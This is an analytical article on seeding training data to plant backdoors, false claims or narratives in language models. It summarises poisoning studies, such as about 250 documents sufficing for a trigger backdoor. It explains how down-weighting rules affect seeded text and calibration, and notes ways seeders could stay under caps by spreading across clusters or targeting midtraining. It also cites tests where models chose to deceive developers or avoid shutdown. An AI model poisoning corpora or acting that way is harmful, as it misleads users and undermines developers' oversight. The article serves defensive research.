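Ordinary data cleaning reduces the absolute amount of seeded text before any weighting. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of a comment campaign would reach a training corpus by inserting simulated comments into pages from Common Crawl. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the later filters. Together, these rates imply that a comment would reach the corpus from 0.13% of all targeted pages, or about 4% of those with a comment section.

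Even 0.13% could be a lot of documents. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. If the 0.13% held across Common Crawl, the campaign would reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

Natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for inserted ones. If a seeder's comments and genuine comments compete on the same question, the filters remove more than nine-tenths of both but lower the ratio of seeded to genuine comments by only about a quarter. This estimate comes from one filtering pipeline and simulated insertion, and real websites may block automated comments that the simulation let through.

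Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a test of this step, rewriting removed text designed to trigger nonsense or repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims, as one would expect when the aim is to keep a page's content and improve its wording. Evidence about hidden triggers may therefore not apply to narratives.

### A fixed number of documents for a simple backdoor

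The best-known evidence for absolute dose concerns *backdoors*, behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger phrase appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The main runs used 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of ordinary text. They ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

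The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This 22-fold difference in share had almost no effect on the result.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the proportion of seeded examples between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many the model had been trained on. Seeded examples were each less effective when many were packed into the same training step, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

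A likely reason for the fixed number is that the trigger has no competition. Ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, so the seeder's relative dose among texts that do is 100%, however large the rest of the corpus is. Claim S does have competition, because the model also trains on 100,000 pages that give other answers to the same question.

Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also points out in its summary that someone who could get a single page into the training data could make that page longer. A cap on the number of documents therefore needs to account for their length, or be replaced by a cap on tokens.

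### False claims and the number of documents

A false claim resembles a seeded narrative more than a gibberish trigger does. Slocum and colleagues tested 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with ordinary web pages in their main setup. The model typically began to endorse the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, needed more documents. The brand preferences levelled off in the same range, but the two designs are too different to conclude much from that.

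The amount of seeded text needed depends on the probability the model already gives to the false claim. Across 24 false claims, the probability of the false answer before fine-tuning accounted for around 60% of the variation in success on most measures. This is indirect evidence that seeded text competes with the model's other training text, since those initial probabilities come largely from that other text. Replacing the people and institutions in the seeded documents with famous ones, invented ones or none made no difference to how far the model accepted the claim, so developers can't rely on a model to discount seeded pages whose sources look obscure.

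For the more plausible claims, a model trained repeatedly on a much smaller set of documents, for the same number of training steps, accepted the claim about as often as one trained on more documents. For one very implausible claim, the acceptance rate fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones. A developer who deletes most of a cluster and then makes several passes over the rest may therefore restore much of the effect for the more plausible claims.

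All of this happened in fine-tuning, at the end of training, with half of the text on one subject. In pretraining the same documents would be spread among billions of others, and the number needed could be quite different.

In a related experiment, additional documents soon stopped helping much. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to treat any statement inside a special tag as true. They trained it on documents about 40 false facts, with each document placed after the tagged fact it was about, and tested it on 80 other facts. The *belief rate* is the fraction of answers that rely on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt.

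| Documents per training fact | Belief rate on new facts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

(The paper's text attributes the 0.08 to one document per fact, but its table shows that it was the original model's rate.) Going from 100 documents per fact to one lowers the rate by only 0.07. The number of different facts mattered far more. In a separate series with 100 documents per fact, the rate reached 0.65 with 100 facts and 0.86 with 10,000. But these figures measure how readily a model accepts new facts in its prompt, not whether it believes a particular fact from its training data, so they are of little use to a seeder who wants to spread one claim.

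### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues tested much larger doses on a subject where seeders are already active. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of *midtraining*, a final stage of pretraining with better data. For two of the models, synthetic documents about AI made up roughly 1% of the data in each stage. The researchers then described situations in which an AI could either act as its developers intend or do something else, such as deceive them or avoid shutdown, and recorded which of the two actions the model assigned the higher probability.

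Without synthetic documents, the base model chose the harmful action in 45% of the situations. Documents about well-behaved AIs lowered this to 9%, while documents about badly behaved ones raised it only to 51%. On situations from textbooks, for which no synthetic documents existed, the rate fell from 40% to 6% with the documents about well-behaved AIs and stayed at 40% with the documents about badly behaved ones.

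Relative dose is one explanation for the asymmetry. Web text already contains many stories of hostile AI, and a model trained without most of the text about AI chose the harmful action in only 31% of the situations. The filter removed about 46 billion tokens. If we count those as the existing text about AI, the 5 billion synthetic tokens in the main stage made up about a tenth of the total. Adding that much text to the side that already dominates changes the balance less than adding it to the scarce side. Tice and colleagues did not vary the balance systematically, so other explanations are possible, such as differences in what the models learned from the two sets of documents.

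The good examples still had an effect after instruction tuning and preference training, unlike most of the brand preferences. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action in 9% of situations, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples did slightly better than the ordinary one after this stage. Later training can therefore preserve, erase or reverse the effect of seeded text, and the amount of seeded text alone doesn't predict which of these will happen.

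Timing also matters. About 500 million synthetic tokens in the final 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as ten times that amount spread throughout. After post-training, the harmful rates were 15.2% with the late tokens and 13.2% with the larger amount. A developer who down-weights narratives in the main web corpus but not in the midtraining data would leave the more sensitive stage open to seeders. Some of the study's midtraining experiments included stories from the Silverbook project, whose total output would more than cover the 500 million tokens needed.

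How much a weighting rule would reduce such a dose depends on how the documents are clustered. The study's good examples, about 2,800 for each situation, totaled about 7.5 million documents. If each situation forms its own cluster, the power rule with α = 0.5 cuts the total to about 142,000, a 53-fold reduction, while a cap of 1,000 documents per cluster cuts the total by less than two-thirds. If all the examples form one cluster about well-behaved AI, the power rule leaves the equivalent of about 2,700 documents and the cap leaves 1,000. Nobody has tested the effect of doses that small in this setting.

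### Caps for thresholds and caps for competition

The experiments above suggest that seeded text can work in two ways. A model learns a behaviour after a certain number of examples if nothing else in the corpus bears on it, as with a secret trigger. If other text gives a different answer, the ratio of seeded text to that other text should also matter.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, isolated the effect of rival text in a small fine-tuning experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a few hundred short replies, all written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable. They then replaced some of the replies with either neutral ones or ones written from a different belief. Both versions kept the same number of original replies, so only the content of the replacements differed. The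 model's specific leaning towards the original belief fell by 6.2 points more when the replacements expressed a rival belief. The number of original replies alone can't explain that difference, though fine-tuning on a few hundred replies is very different from pretraining on the web.

If a behaviour appears once the corpus contains a certain number of documents, whatever else it contains, a cap of K can prevent it only if K is below that number. In the backdoor experiments, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, so a cap of 100 would be low enough, while a cap of 1,000 would leave all 250. The power rule with α = 0.5 would reduce 250 documents to an effective count of about 16. Both rules would work only if the grouping method put the documents in one cluster, which is doubtful here because each document began with a different ordinary text and continued with random tokens. A seeded narrative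 is easier to group, but the threshold applies to the total across all its clusters. Under a cap of 100, a story told in 100 clusters of 200 pages each still has an effective count of 10,000.

With competing claims, K matters only in relation to the rival text. If M is the combined effective count of all the other clusters on the question, the seeder's share stays at or below q when

K ≤ M · q / (1 − q)

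Suppose the developer wants to hold S to 5% of the text. If A forms 300 clusters of 300 pages and B forms one large cluster, a cap of 5,000 pages per cluster is low enough, because A keeps its 90,000 pages while B and S get 5,000 each. On an obscure question with 50 unrelated genuine pages and 900 from a seeder, a cap of 1,000 leaves the seeder with 94.7% of the text, and the developer would need a cap of 2 to bring that below 5%. Graf and colleagues raise the same concern about languages with little text online, where a modest campaign could supply a large part of the available material.

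No single cap K suits both cases, because one low enough for the backdoor is far too low for the first case. At K = 100, A would lose two-thirds of its pages and B would lose 99%, although a cap of 5,000 was already enough to hold the seeder to 5%. On the obscure question, K = 100 would still leave the seeder with two-thirds of the text.

When A and B each form a single cluster above the cap, lowering K still leaves S with a third of the text. A capped seeder's share of the text on a question falls to 5% or less only if the rest is equivalent to at least 19 clusters at the cap. A developer could instead cap S alone, which at K = 1,000 would leave it with 1% of the text, but the developer would need a way to tell the seeder's cluster from a popular view.

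The dose experiments don't show how these two effects combine under down-weighting, because Graf et al. and Souly et al. changed the amount of seeded text without reducing the other text on the same subject. A uniform weighting rule reduces both, so S could fall from 20,000 documents to 141 while its share of the text on the question rises by more than half. If the absolute dose matters more, as the brand experiment suggests, the model should favour S less. If the balance matters more, it should favour S more. Testing this would require training models on the same disputed question with and without the weighting, then measuring how often they repeat the seeder's claim.

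## How page counts become probabilities, and what weighting does to calibration

Down-weighting changes how much of the training text supports each claim, and training turns those amounts into probabilities. To make the effect easier to see, this part of the example leaves out the seeder and has only the 90,000 pages for view A and the 10,000 for view B. Suppose every page contains the same sentence about the disputed question, except that the last word is either "A" or "B".

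### Why training reproduces frequencies

If a model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average loss on that last word is

L(q) = −0.9 · ln q − 0.1 · ln(1 − q)

Suppose nine pages out of ten say A, and a model gives A probability q. If q is close to 1, the model has almost no loss on the nine pages and a very large loss on the tenth. The average loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.33 at q = 0.9, and 0.47 at q = 0.99. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), so the minimum is at q = 0.9, the share of pages that say A. With any number of possible answers, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of those answers in the text.

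Real pages word a claim in many ways, but the token losses in a passage add up to −ln of the probability of the whole passage, so the argument also holds for complete statements. The combined probability of all the wordings of A should match the share of text that makes claim A. That share varies with context. If B's supporters mostly write on forums, a model should give B a higher probability after text that looks like a forum post. The 90% for A is only an average over all the contexts in which the question comes up.

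With weighting, the weighted shares replace the 0.9 and 0.1 in the formula, which changes the value of q that minimizes it. Under the power rule with α = 0.5, that value is 0.75. With a cap of 1,000, it is 0.5.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures the distance from the original frequencies p to the model's probabilities q:

D = Σ p · ln(p/q)

It equals the model's extra average loss on the original text compared with a model that matches the original frequencies. It is measured in nats, the unit for any loss that uses natural logarithms.

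| Rule | Shares of A / B | Divergence from 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 90% / 10% | 0 |
| Cap, K = 50,000 | 83.3% / 16.7% | 0.02 nats |
| Power, α = 0.5 | 75% / 25% | 0.07 nats |
| Logarithm | 54.9% / 45.1% | 0.29 nats |
| Cap, K = 1,000 | 50% / 50% | 0.37 nats |

The power rule raises the average loss on the deciding word from 0.33 to 0.40, while the cap of 1,000 more than doubles it, to 0.69.

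The effect on users depends on how the developer has the product choose answers. If it always returns the most probable answer, it returns A whether A's probability is 90% or 75%, so users see no change from the power rule. At 50%, small accidents of training or wording determine whether it returns A or B. If the product instead draws answers at random according to their probabilities, the power rule raises the rate of B answers from one in ten to one in four.

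### Three meanings of calibration

People use "calibration" for at least three different comparisons, each between probabilities and some set of frequencies. The divergences in the table measure *fidelity to the text*, which is how closely the probabilities match the unweighted page shares. Any rule that changes those shares makes the match worse.

In research on language models, calibration more often means *confidence matched to correctness*. A model is calibrated in this sense if it is right on about 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70%. Down-weighting can make this better or worse. Suppose there are 100 disputed questions, each with pages split 90/10. A model that matches the page counts gives the more common answer a probability of 90% each time. If that answer is right on 90 of the questions, the model's confidence is correct. If it is right on only 75,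 the model is overconfident, and the power rule with α = 0.5 would correct this by lowering its confidence to 75%. If it is right on 97, the model is already underconfident, and the power rule makes it more so. A cap that produces 50/50 gives the right confidence only if the more common answer is right on 50 of the questions.

Seeding can make the larger side of a dispute less reliable, which is a reason to use some weighting on questions that attract seeders. That reason doesn't extend to most factual questions, where a large majority of pages is probably a good sign that an answer is right.

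The *accuracy of prevalence estimates* is a separate matter. These estimates should match the holder share of A, which is the share of people who hold that view. A model may have learned this share from reports of opinion surveys rather than from the number of pages.

Post-training can change a model's calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning than before. The argument from the loss function therefore applies to base models, and an assistant built on one may express its confidence quite differently.

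### Recovering the original shares

The power rule is reversible, because anyone who knows α can work out the original page shares p from the weighted shares q:

p ∝ q^(1/α)

When α = 0.5, squaring 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.5625 and 0.0625, and dividing each result by their sum gives 90% and 10% again.

Squaring also magnifies errors. If the model gives A 72% rather than 75%, the recovered share is 86.9%. A lower α magnifies errors more. At α = 0.25, A's weighted share is 63.4%, and an estimate three points too low gives a recovered share of 84.4%.

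The formula also assumes one cluster per view, which is a more serious problem. If A's pages split into nine equal clusters, the weighted shares are still 90% and 10%, and squaring them would wrongly give A 98.8%. To correct for this, a developer would have to know the number and sizes of A's clusters.

Reversing the logarithm requires the total number of pages on the question, because the same ratio of cluster sizes gives different weighted shares at different scales. Even with the total, a small error in the model's probability can change the recovered share a lot. If the model gives A 52% instead of 54.9%, the recovered share drops from 90% to 72%.

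No such calculation works for a cap of 1,000. If A and B have 100,000 pages between them and each has at least 1,000, the weighted shares are 50/50 whether A had 1% of the pages or 99%. If B had only 500 pages, it would get a third of the weighted text, and someone who knew K could work out B's size but would learn only that A had at least 1,000. The keep-one rule loses more information because it also removes the differences among small clusters. The Tencent rule that keeps fewer copies of very common passages can't be reversed either. Before its adjustment for length, it leaves between seven and eight copies whether a passage occurs 10 times or 77 times.

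A weighting rule can keep the split closer to the original and still be harder to reverse. A cap of 50,000 pages gives 83.3/16.7, which is closer to 90/10 than the power rule's 75/25. But any page count for A of 50,000 or more would give the same result, so we can infer only that A was at least five times as common as B.

### The correction for undersampled classes

Statisticians worked on a simpler version of this problem long before large language models. Fraud is rare among card transactions, so people who train a fraud detector often discard most of the legitimate transactions, a step called undersampling. The detector then overestimates the chance of fraud in new transactions, where fraud is as rare as ever. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a formula that converts a probability that is correct at one base rate into the probability that is correct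 at another. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, studied the particular case of undersampling. If a developer keeps every example of the rare class and a random fraction β of the common class, and the trained model gives the rare class a probability q, the corrected probability is

p = βq / (1 − q + βq)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The formula multiplies the odds of the rare class by β. Suppose a developer keeps all 10,000 pages for B and a random 10,000 of the pages for A, so that β = 1/9. The formula then changes a probability of 50% for B to 10%, which is B's original share of the pages, and a probability of 30% to 4.5%.

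For a general weighting rule, β is the weight of a page for A divided by the weight of a page for B. The power rule with α = 0.5 gives these pages weights of 1/300 and 1/100, so β is 1/3, and the correction changes B's 25% to 10%. With a cap of 1,000, the weights are 1/90 and 1/10, and the correction again gives 10%. A developer who recorded the weights can therefore correct even for a cap. But the weight of a page in a capped cluster is K divided by the size of the cluster, so the developer could calculate the page counts from the recorded weights without using the model.

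This correction has an advantage over squaring even under the power rule, because it works for individual prompts. Suppose 5,000 of the pages for each view come from forums. After text that looks like a forum post, a model trained without weighting should give each view 50%. A model trained with the power rule gives A only 25%, because each page for A has a third of the weight of a page for B. Multiplying A's odds by three restores the 50%. Squaring the odds would instead give A 10%, because squaring corrects only the overall shares.

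Elkan's proof assumes that only the base rate changes, so the kept pages for A must be a fair sample of all the pages for A. He warns that choosing examples by a fixed rule can introduce bias if the choice is related to some property of the examples. *SemDeDup* and *D4* carry this risk because both choose pages by their distance from the centre of a cluster. Weighting by cluster size also breaks the assumption if one view is spread across clusters of different sizes. Each page in a smaller cluster then gets more weight than a page in a larger one, which changes the mix of arguments for the view as well as its total share. No single β can correct for both changes.

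Free text causes further difficulties. A fraud detector has two possible outputs, but a language model spreads its probability over countless sentences, some of which support A, some B, and some both or neither. Someone would have to sort these sentences before calculating the odds to multiply. The weights also affect answers to questions that depend on the dispute without mentioning it, and it is unclear which β would apply to those.

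The formula also assumes that the model fits its weighted training data exactly, as Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) point out in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*. A common alternative, Platt's scaling, fits a simple S-shaped curve from the model's probabilities to the real outcomes, using data in the original proportions. Phelps and colleagues prove that this cannot correctly adjust a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly, because the correct adjustment shifts the logarithm of the odds by a constant, ln β, and the usual curve has the wrong shape for that. They recommend fitting a more flexible curve to the logarithm of the model's odds. Their simulations used at least 100,000 cases with known outcomes to fit the adjustment. A fraud team may well have that many, but a disputed claim is a single question, and a curve fitted on other questions would help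 only if the model's errors on them were similar.

### Whether models really follow frequencies

These calculations all assume that a trained model's probabilities end up close to the frequencies in its text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch on math problems with contradictory solutions. In the main experiments, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, all errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

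Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with one incorrect answer and counted how often the model preferred the correct one. That comparison favours the correct answer even if the model has no preference for it. If the error could take ten forms, a model that simply reproduced the frequencies would give the correct answer 50% and each form of the error about 5%, and so the correct answer would win every time. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of every error that the generator could have produced:

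share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that follows frequencies has a share of exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take. The table gives the results for models with 86 million parameters.

| Incorrect solutions per correct one | Share of the correct solution | Share if the model followed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a consistent false rule | 48.8% | 50% |
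| One, random | 59.0% | 50% |
| Two, random | 44.9% | 33.3% |
| Four, random | 36.1% | 20% |

(The last two rows use a broader set of problems, on which one random error per problem gives 56.3%.)

When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the models stayed close to the frequencies. The shortfall of about one point arises mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings get higher probabilities. Models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters gave the correct solution between 49.3% and 50.7%. A similar test on Wikipedia text, with every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", also showed no preference for the original facts. With random errors, however, the correct solution got more than its share of the text, apparently because a model can learn to predict a consistent answer from the problem but not a random one.

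Krestnikov also varied the proportions of the two rules, in models with only 3.5 million parameters. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. These percentages measure how often the model preferred the false solution, not the probability it gave that solution. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would prefer the more common rule in every pair, so these models leaned towards the majority without matching the frequencies exactly on each problem.

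In a further experiment, the false solution looked irregular but depended on one visible digit of the problem, so a model could learn which error to expect. The correct solution's share fell to about 44%, compared with about 55% for random errors. The models may have moved towards the false answers or just become less sure of the correct one, and Krestnikov's data can't separate the two. The result for consistent rules also has an exception, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. It lost to the correct solution by 44% to 56%, and nobody has explained why.

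The paper's title refers to an earlier explanation, that models prefer whichever set of answers compresses best. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the two experiments meant to support it, because they mainly measured how many forms the errors took. The remaining result is modest and comes from small models trained on artificial mathematics, but it bears directly on the weighting rules. Views A and B each make one consistent claim, so the closest comparison is the consistent false rule, where the models followed the frequencies. If a cap makes A and B equally common in the weighted text, these results give no reason to expect the model to move back towards the original majority or towards the truth. If B's 10,000 pages instead each gave a different answer, the model might well give A a probability above its share of the pages.

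### Facts that appear once

Calibration to the text can also make a model state falsehoods about obscure facts. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, a model that is well calibrated to its training text must sometimes do this, even if every statement in the text is true. Their result concerns *arbitrary* facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't apply to sums or anything else that follows a rule.

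The proof relies on a method that Good published in 1953, building on work with Turing, for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Take 100 documents with one fact each, in which 20 facts appear once and 40 facts appear twice. The *monofact rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents, here 20%. Good's method uses it as an estimate of the chance that the next document will contain a fact that none of the first 100 did. A model that reflects this should give about 20% of its probability to statements outside its training text. But it can't tell which of those statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In general,

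hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − small terms

where the hallucination rate is the fraction of generated statements that are false. The small terms shrink as the number of documents grows and as false possibilities outnumber facts by a larger factor. A model could avoid falsehoods by repeating only what it has seen, but it would then give no probability to a fifth of what people write, which is a miscalibration of 0.2.

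To measure miscalibration in this formula, Kalai and Vempala group all the statements to which a model gives the same probability and compare that probability with the group's average frequency. A model that gives A and B 50% each has a miscalibration of zero, because their frequencies of 90% and 10% average 50%. One that gives them 75% and 25% has a miscalibration of 0.15. By this measure the cap of 1,000 does better than the power rule, although it discards the information about which view had more pages. Low miscalibration in this formula is therefore no evidence that a model's probabilities reflect how common different claims are.

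Miao and Kearns (2025; journal version February 2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between the monofact rate and the hallucination rate. They began with models that predict each word only from the one before it, trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%.

They then fine-tuned four older language models on synthetic biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. In one experiment the monofact rate was about 28%. For the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times each. In T5-Small, an encoder-decoder model, the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as what a person's birthday is, stayed about the same as when the repetition began. Without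 the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed high.

The gains were much smaller in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to current chatbots. Their hallucination rate fell by 8–10% when the repetition came at the start of training and rose when it came at the end. Repeating biographies at both stages had little effect in any of the models. Miao and Kearns think repetition makes a model overconfident about some facts, so it states those more often and less often makes claims in areas where it can't distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. They also warn that the model may bring up the repeated facts when they are irrelevant. They see the results as a challenge to removing every duplicate.

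### Possible effects of keeping one page

Neither study tested down-weighting, so we can only infer its effect on hallucination. A keep-one rule applied to the 100 documents above would leave 60, each with a different fact, and the monofact rate would rise from 20% to 100%. The bound doesn't directly apply to these 60, because it assumes that the documents are independent draws from the original text. The original 20% is still the better estimate of how much future text will be new. But the model trains only on the remaining documents, which don't show that the known facts cover most of what people write. A model trained on such a sample could learn to treat unfamiliar statements as normal, and might invent more of them.

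The biographies offer some support. Miao and Kearns trained models on sets of 10,000 biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models trained on sets with lower rates hallucinated less and learned faster. Those sets also contained fewer different people, so the models had less to learn. A developer who applied a keep-one rule and filled the freed space with new pages would create much the same contrast, with the same amount of text but more facts that appear only once.

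Training on the surviving pages several times would probably not have the same effect as the original repetition, because extra passes repeat every fact equally. In the simple film models, the benefit came from repeating only some statements, and it disappeared once Miao and Kearns duplicated all of them. But larger networks memorise more with each pass, so the comparison isn't exact.

Other weighting rules should carry less of this risk. A cap of 1,000 creates no new monofacts because it leaves facts with fewer pages unchanged, although it is the rule that erases the difference between A and B. The power rule with α = 0.5 counts two pages as 1.4 documents and four as two, so facts with more pages still have more weight. However, a developer who applies the rule by deleting pages might round some facts down to a single page. The risk also depends on how the developer defines clusters. If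 a keep-one rule removes only near-identical copies, a fact that two people reported independently still appears twice. If it treats all pages that make the same claim as one narrative cluster, every fact could end up with one page.

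## What models know about which views are widespread

Down-weighting could affect three abilities of a model: giving its own answer to a question, imitating the answers of a population, and stating how common a view is (prevalence knowledge). To test these abilities on fear of AI, a researcher could first ask the model whether AI is something to fear. The researcher could then ask it a thousand times to reply as a randomly chosen adult would, and compare the spread of replies with a survey. Finally, the researcher could ask what percentage of adults fear AI. The results may differ, since a model could answer that AI is not frightening, give frightened replies 90% of the time when it imitates the public, and estimate that half of adults are frightened.

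Page counts affect the model's own answer mainly by determining which side has more text. A weighting rule changes that answer only if it reverses the order of the two sides or brings them close to a tie, and post-training may replace the answer. Weighting more easily changes the spread of imitated replies, because a base model's replies should follow the weighted shares, and a cap of 1,000 makes those shares equal for A and B.

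Down-weighting should do less damage to what a model learns from poll reports about how common a view is. The reports argue for neither side, so a perfect grouping method would put them in their own cluster, usually too small for the cap to apply. A method that groups by topic might put them with the 90,000 pages for A, where each page has 1/90 of its normal weight. If nobody has run a poll, the model has only the amount of text on each side and phrases such as "most people believe", which a seeder can also write. It is unclear how well a model can turn the amount of text into a percentage, because next-word prediction rewards it for expecting claim A on nine pages out of ten, but the figure "90%" isn't written on any of them.

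The amount of text expressing a view can also be a poor guide to how many people hold it. Silverbook guesses that the AI misbehaves in 70% of AI fiction. Even if that figure were exact, it would be a poor estimate of how many people fear AI, because most plots need something to go wrong. His project's friendly stories would lower the percentage without changing how many people fear AI.

### Political stances in the corpus and in the model

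Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political leanings of training text with those of the models trained on it. They studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters whose training data hardly overlap. From each pretraining corpus they randomly sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, used as a classifier, labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% were political, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The true ratio may be higher, because on a test set of news articles the classifier found 59% of the left-leaning items and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

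A further model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled documents as supporting or opposing a position on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. The stance of a corpus on an issue is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. The 90,000 pages for A and 10,000 for B would give a stance of 0.8 towards A.

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances with 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They paired six wordings of each statement with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to each pairing, for 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always supports a policy scores 1, and one that always opposes it scores −1. The table shows how closely the two sets of eight stances match.

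| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Main pretraining corpus | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base | Midtraining corpus | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3, after instruction tuning | Instruction data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | Pretraining corpus | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
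| Pythia | Pretraining corpus | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The intervals are wide because each correlation is calculated from only eight data points, and Pythia often failed to give a usable answer. Still, the OLMo base model already leans the same way politically as its training text, so post-training can't be the only source of its political lean.

Ceron and colleagues caution that these figures don't show that changing the data would change the model in proportion. The stances in the pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's training text almost as well as Falcon's own. The side with more pages also usually has other advantages, such as a wider range of arguments. A cap of 1,000 would cut the number of pages but still leave up to 1,000 that contain those arguments. The cap may therefore change little if models learn their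 positions from the arguments, but a lot if they learn them from the number of pages.

A correlation also can't detect how the power rule weakens stances. Suppose supporters outnumber opponents by 1.5, 2, 3 and 9 to one on four issues, which gives stances of 0.20, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.80. With α = 0.5 these shrink to 0.10, 0.17, 0.27 and 0.50. The two sets still correlate at more than 0.99, because a correlation ignores overall scale. A model trained on the weighted text could therefore correlate almost perfectly with the original corpus while supporting every position much less consistently.

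An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025), compared models' answers with both text and public opinion, using a survey on 32 US Supreme Court cases with at least 1,500 respondents per case. The researchers searched five open corpora for documents on each case, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate how far each document supported the court's decision, and collected 30 answers per case from eight chat models. The models' answers strongly reflected the leanings of the documents but had no strong correlation with those of the public. Only two of the eight models had trained on exactly the corpus they were compared with, and some cases had few documents (206 for a case about lethal injection in one corpus). But the result suggests that a model's own answers follow the share of pages that express a view more than the share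 of people who hold it.

### Describing a population and imitating it

Researchers began scoring models against opinion surveys on a large scale in 2023. OpinionQA took its questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, and GlobalOpinionQA took its questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. Both measured a model's opinions by the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, such as "A" or "B". In early results, models matched the opinions of some groups much better than others, and tended to be closer to those of Western populations.

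Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that this way of reading opinions understates what models know. They compared it with two alternatives, in which a model either writes out a sequence of 30 answers as if drawn from the group, or states the percentage for each option. The score is the total variation distance,

TV = ½ · Σ |survey share − model share|

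summed over the options. If 54% of a group say yes and a model puts the figure at 90%, the distance is 0.36. The table gives averages over questions from OpinionQA, questions from GlobalOpinionQA and a new set about interest in books. Lower is better, and giving every option the same share scores 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 written answers | Probabilities of answer letters |
|---|---|---|---|
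| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

When their estimates were read from the probabilities they gave to the answer letters, all three models did worse than a uniform guess, because they put nearly all their probability on one or two options. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this. When Meister and colleagues told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip, the probabilities it gave to heads and tails were badly off, even though the prompt contained the right numbers. The percentages it stated and the sequences of flips it wrote out were much closer to the coin's bias.

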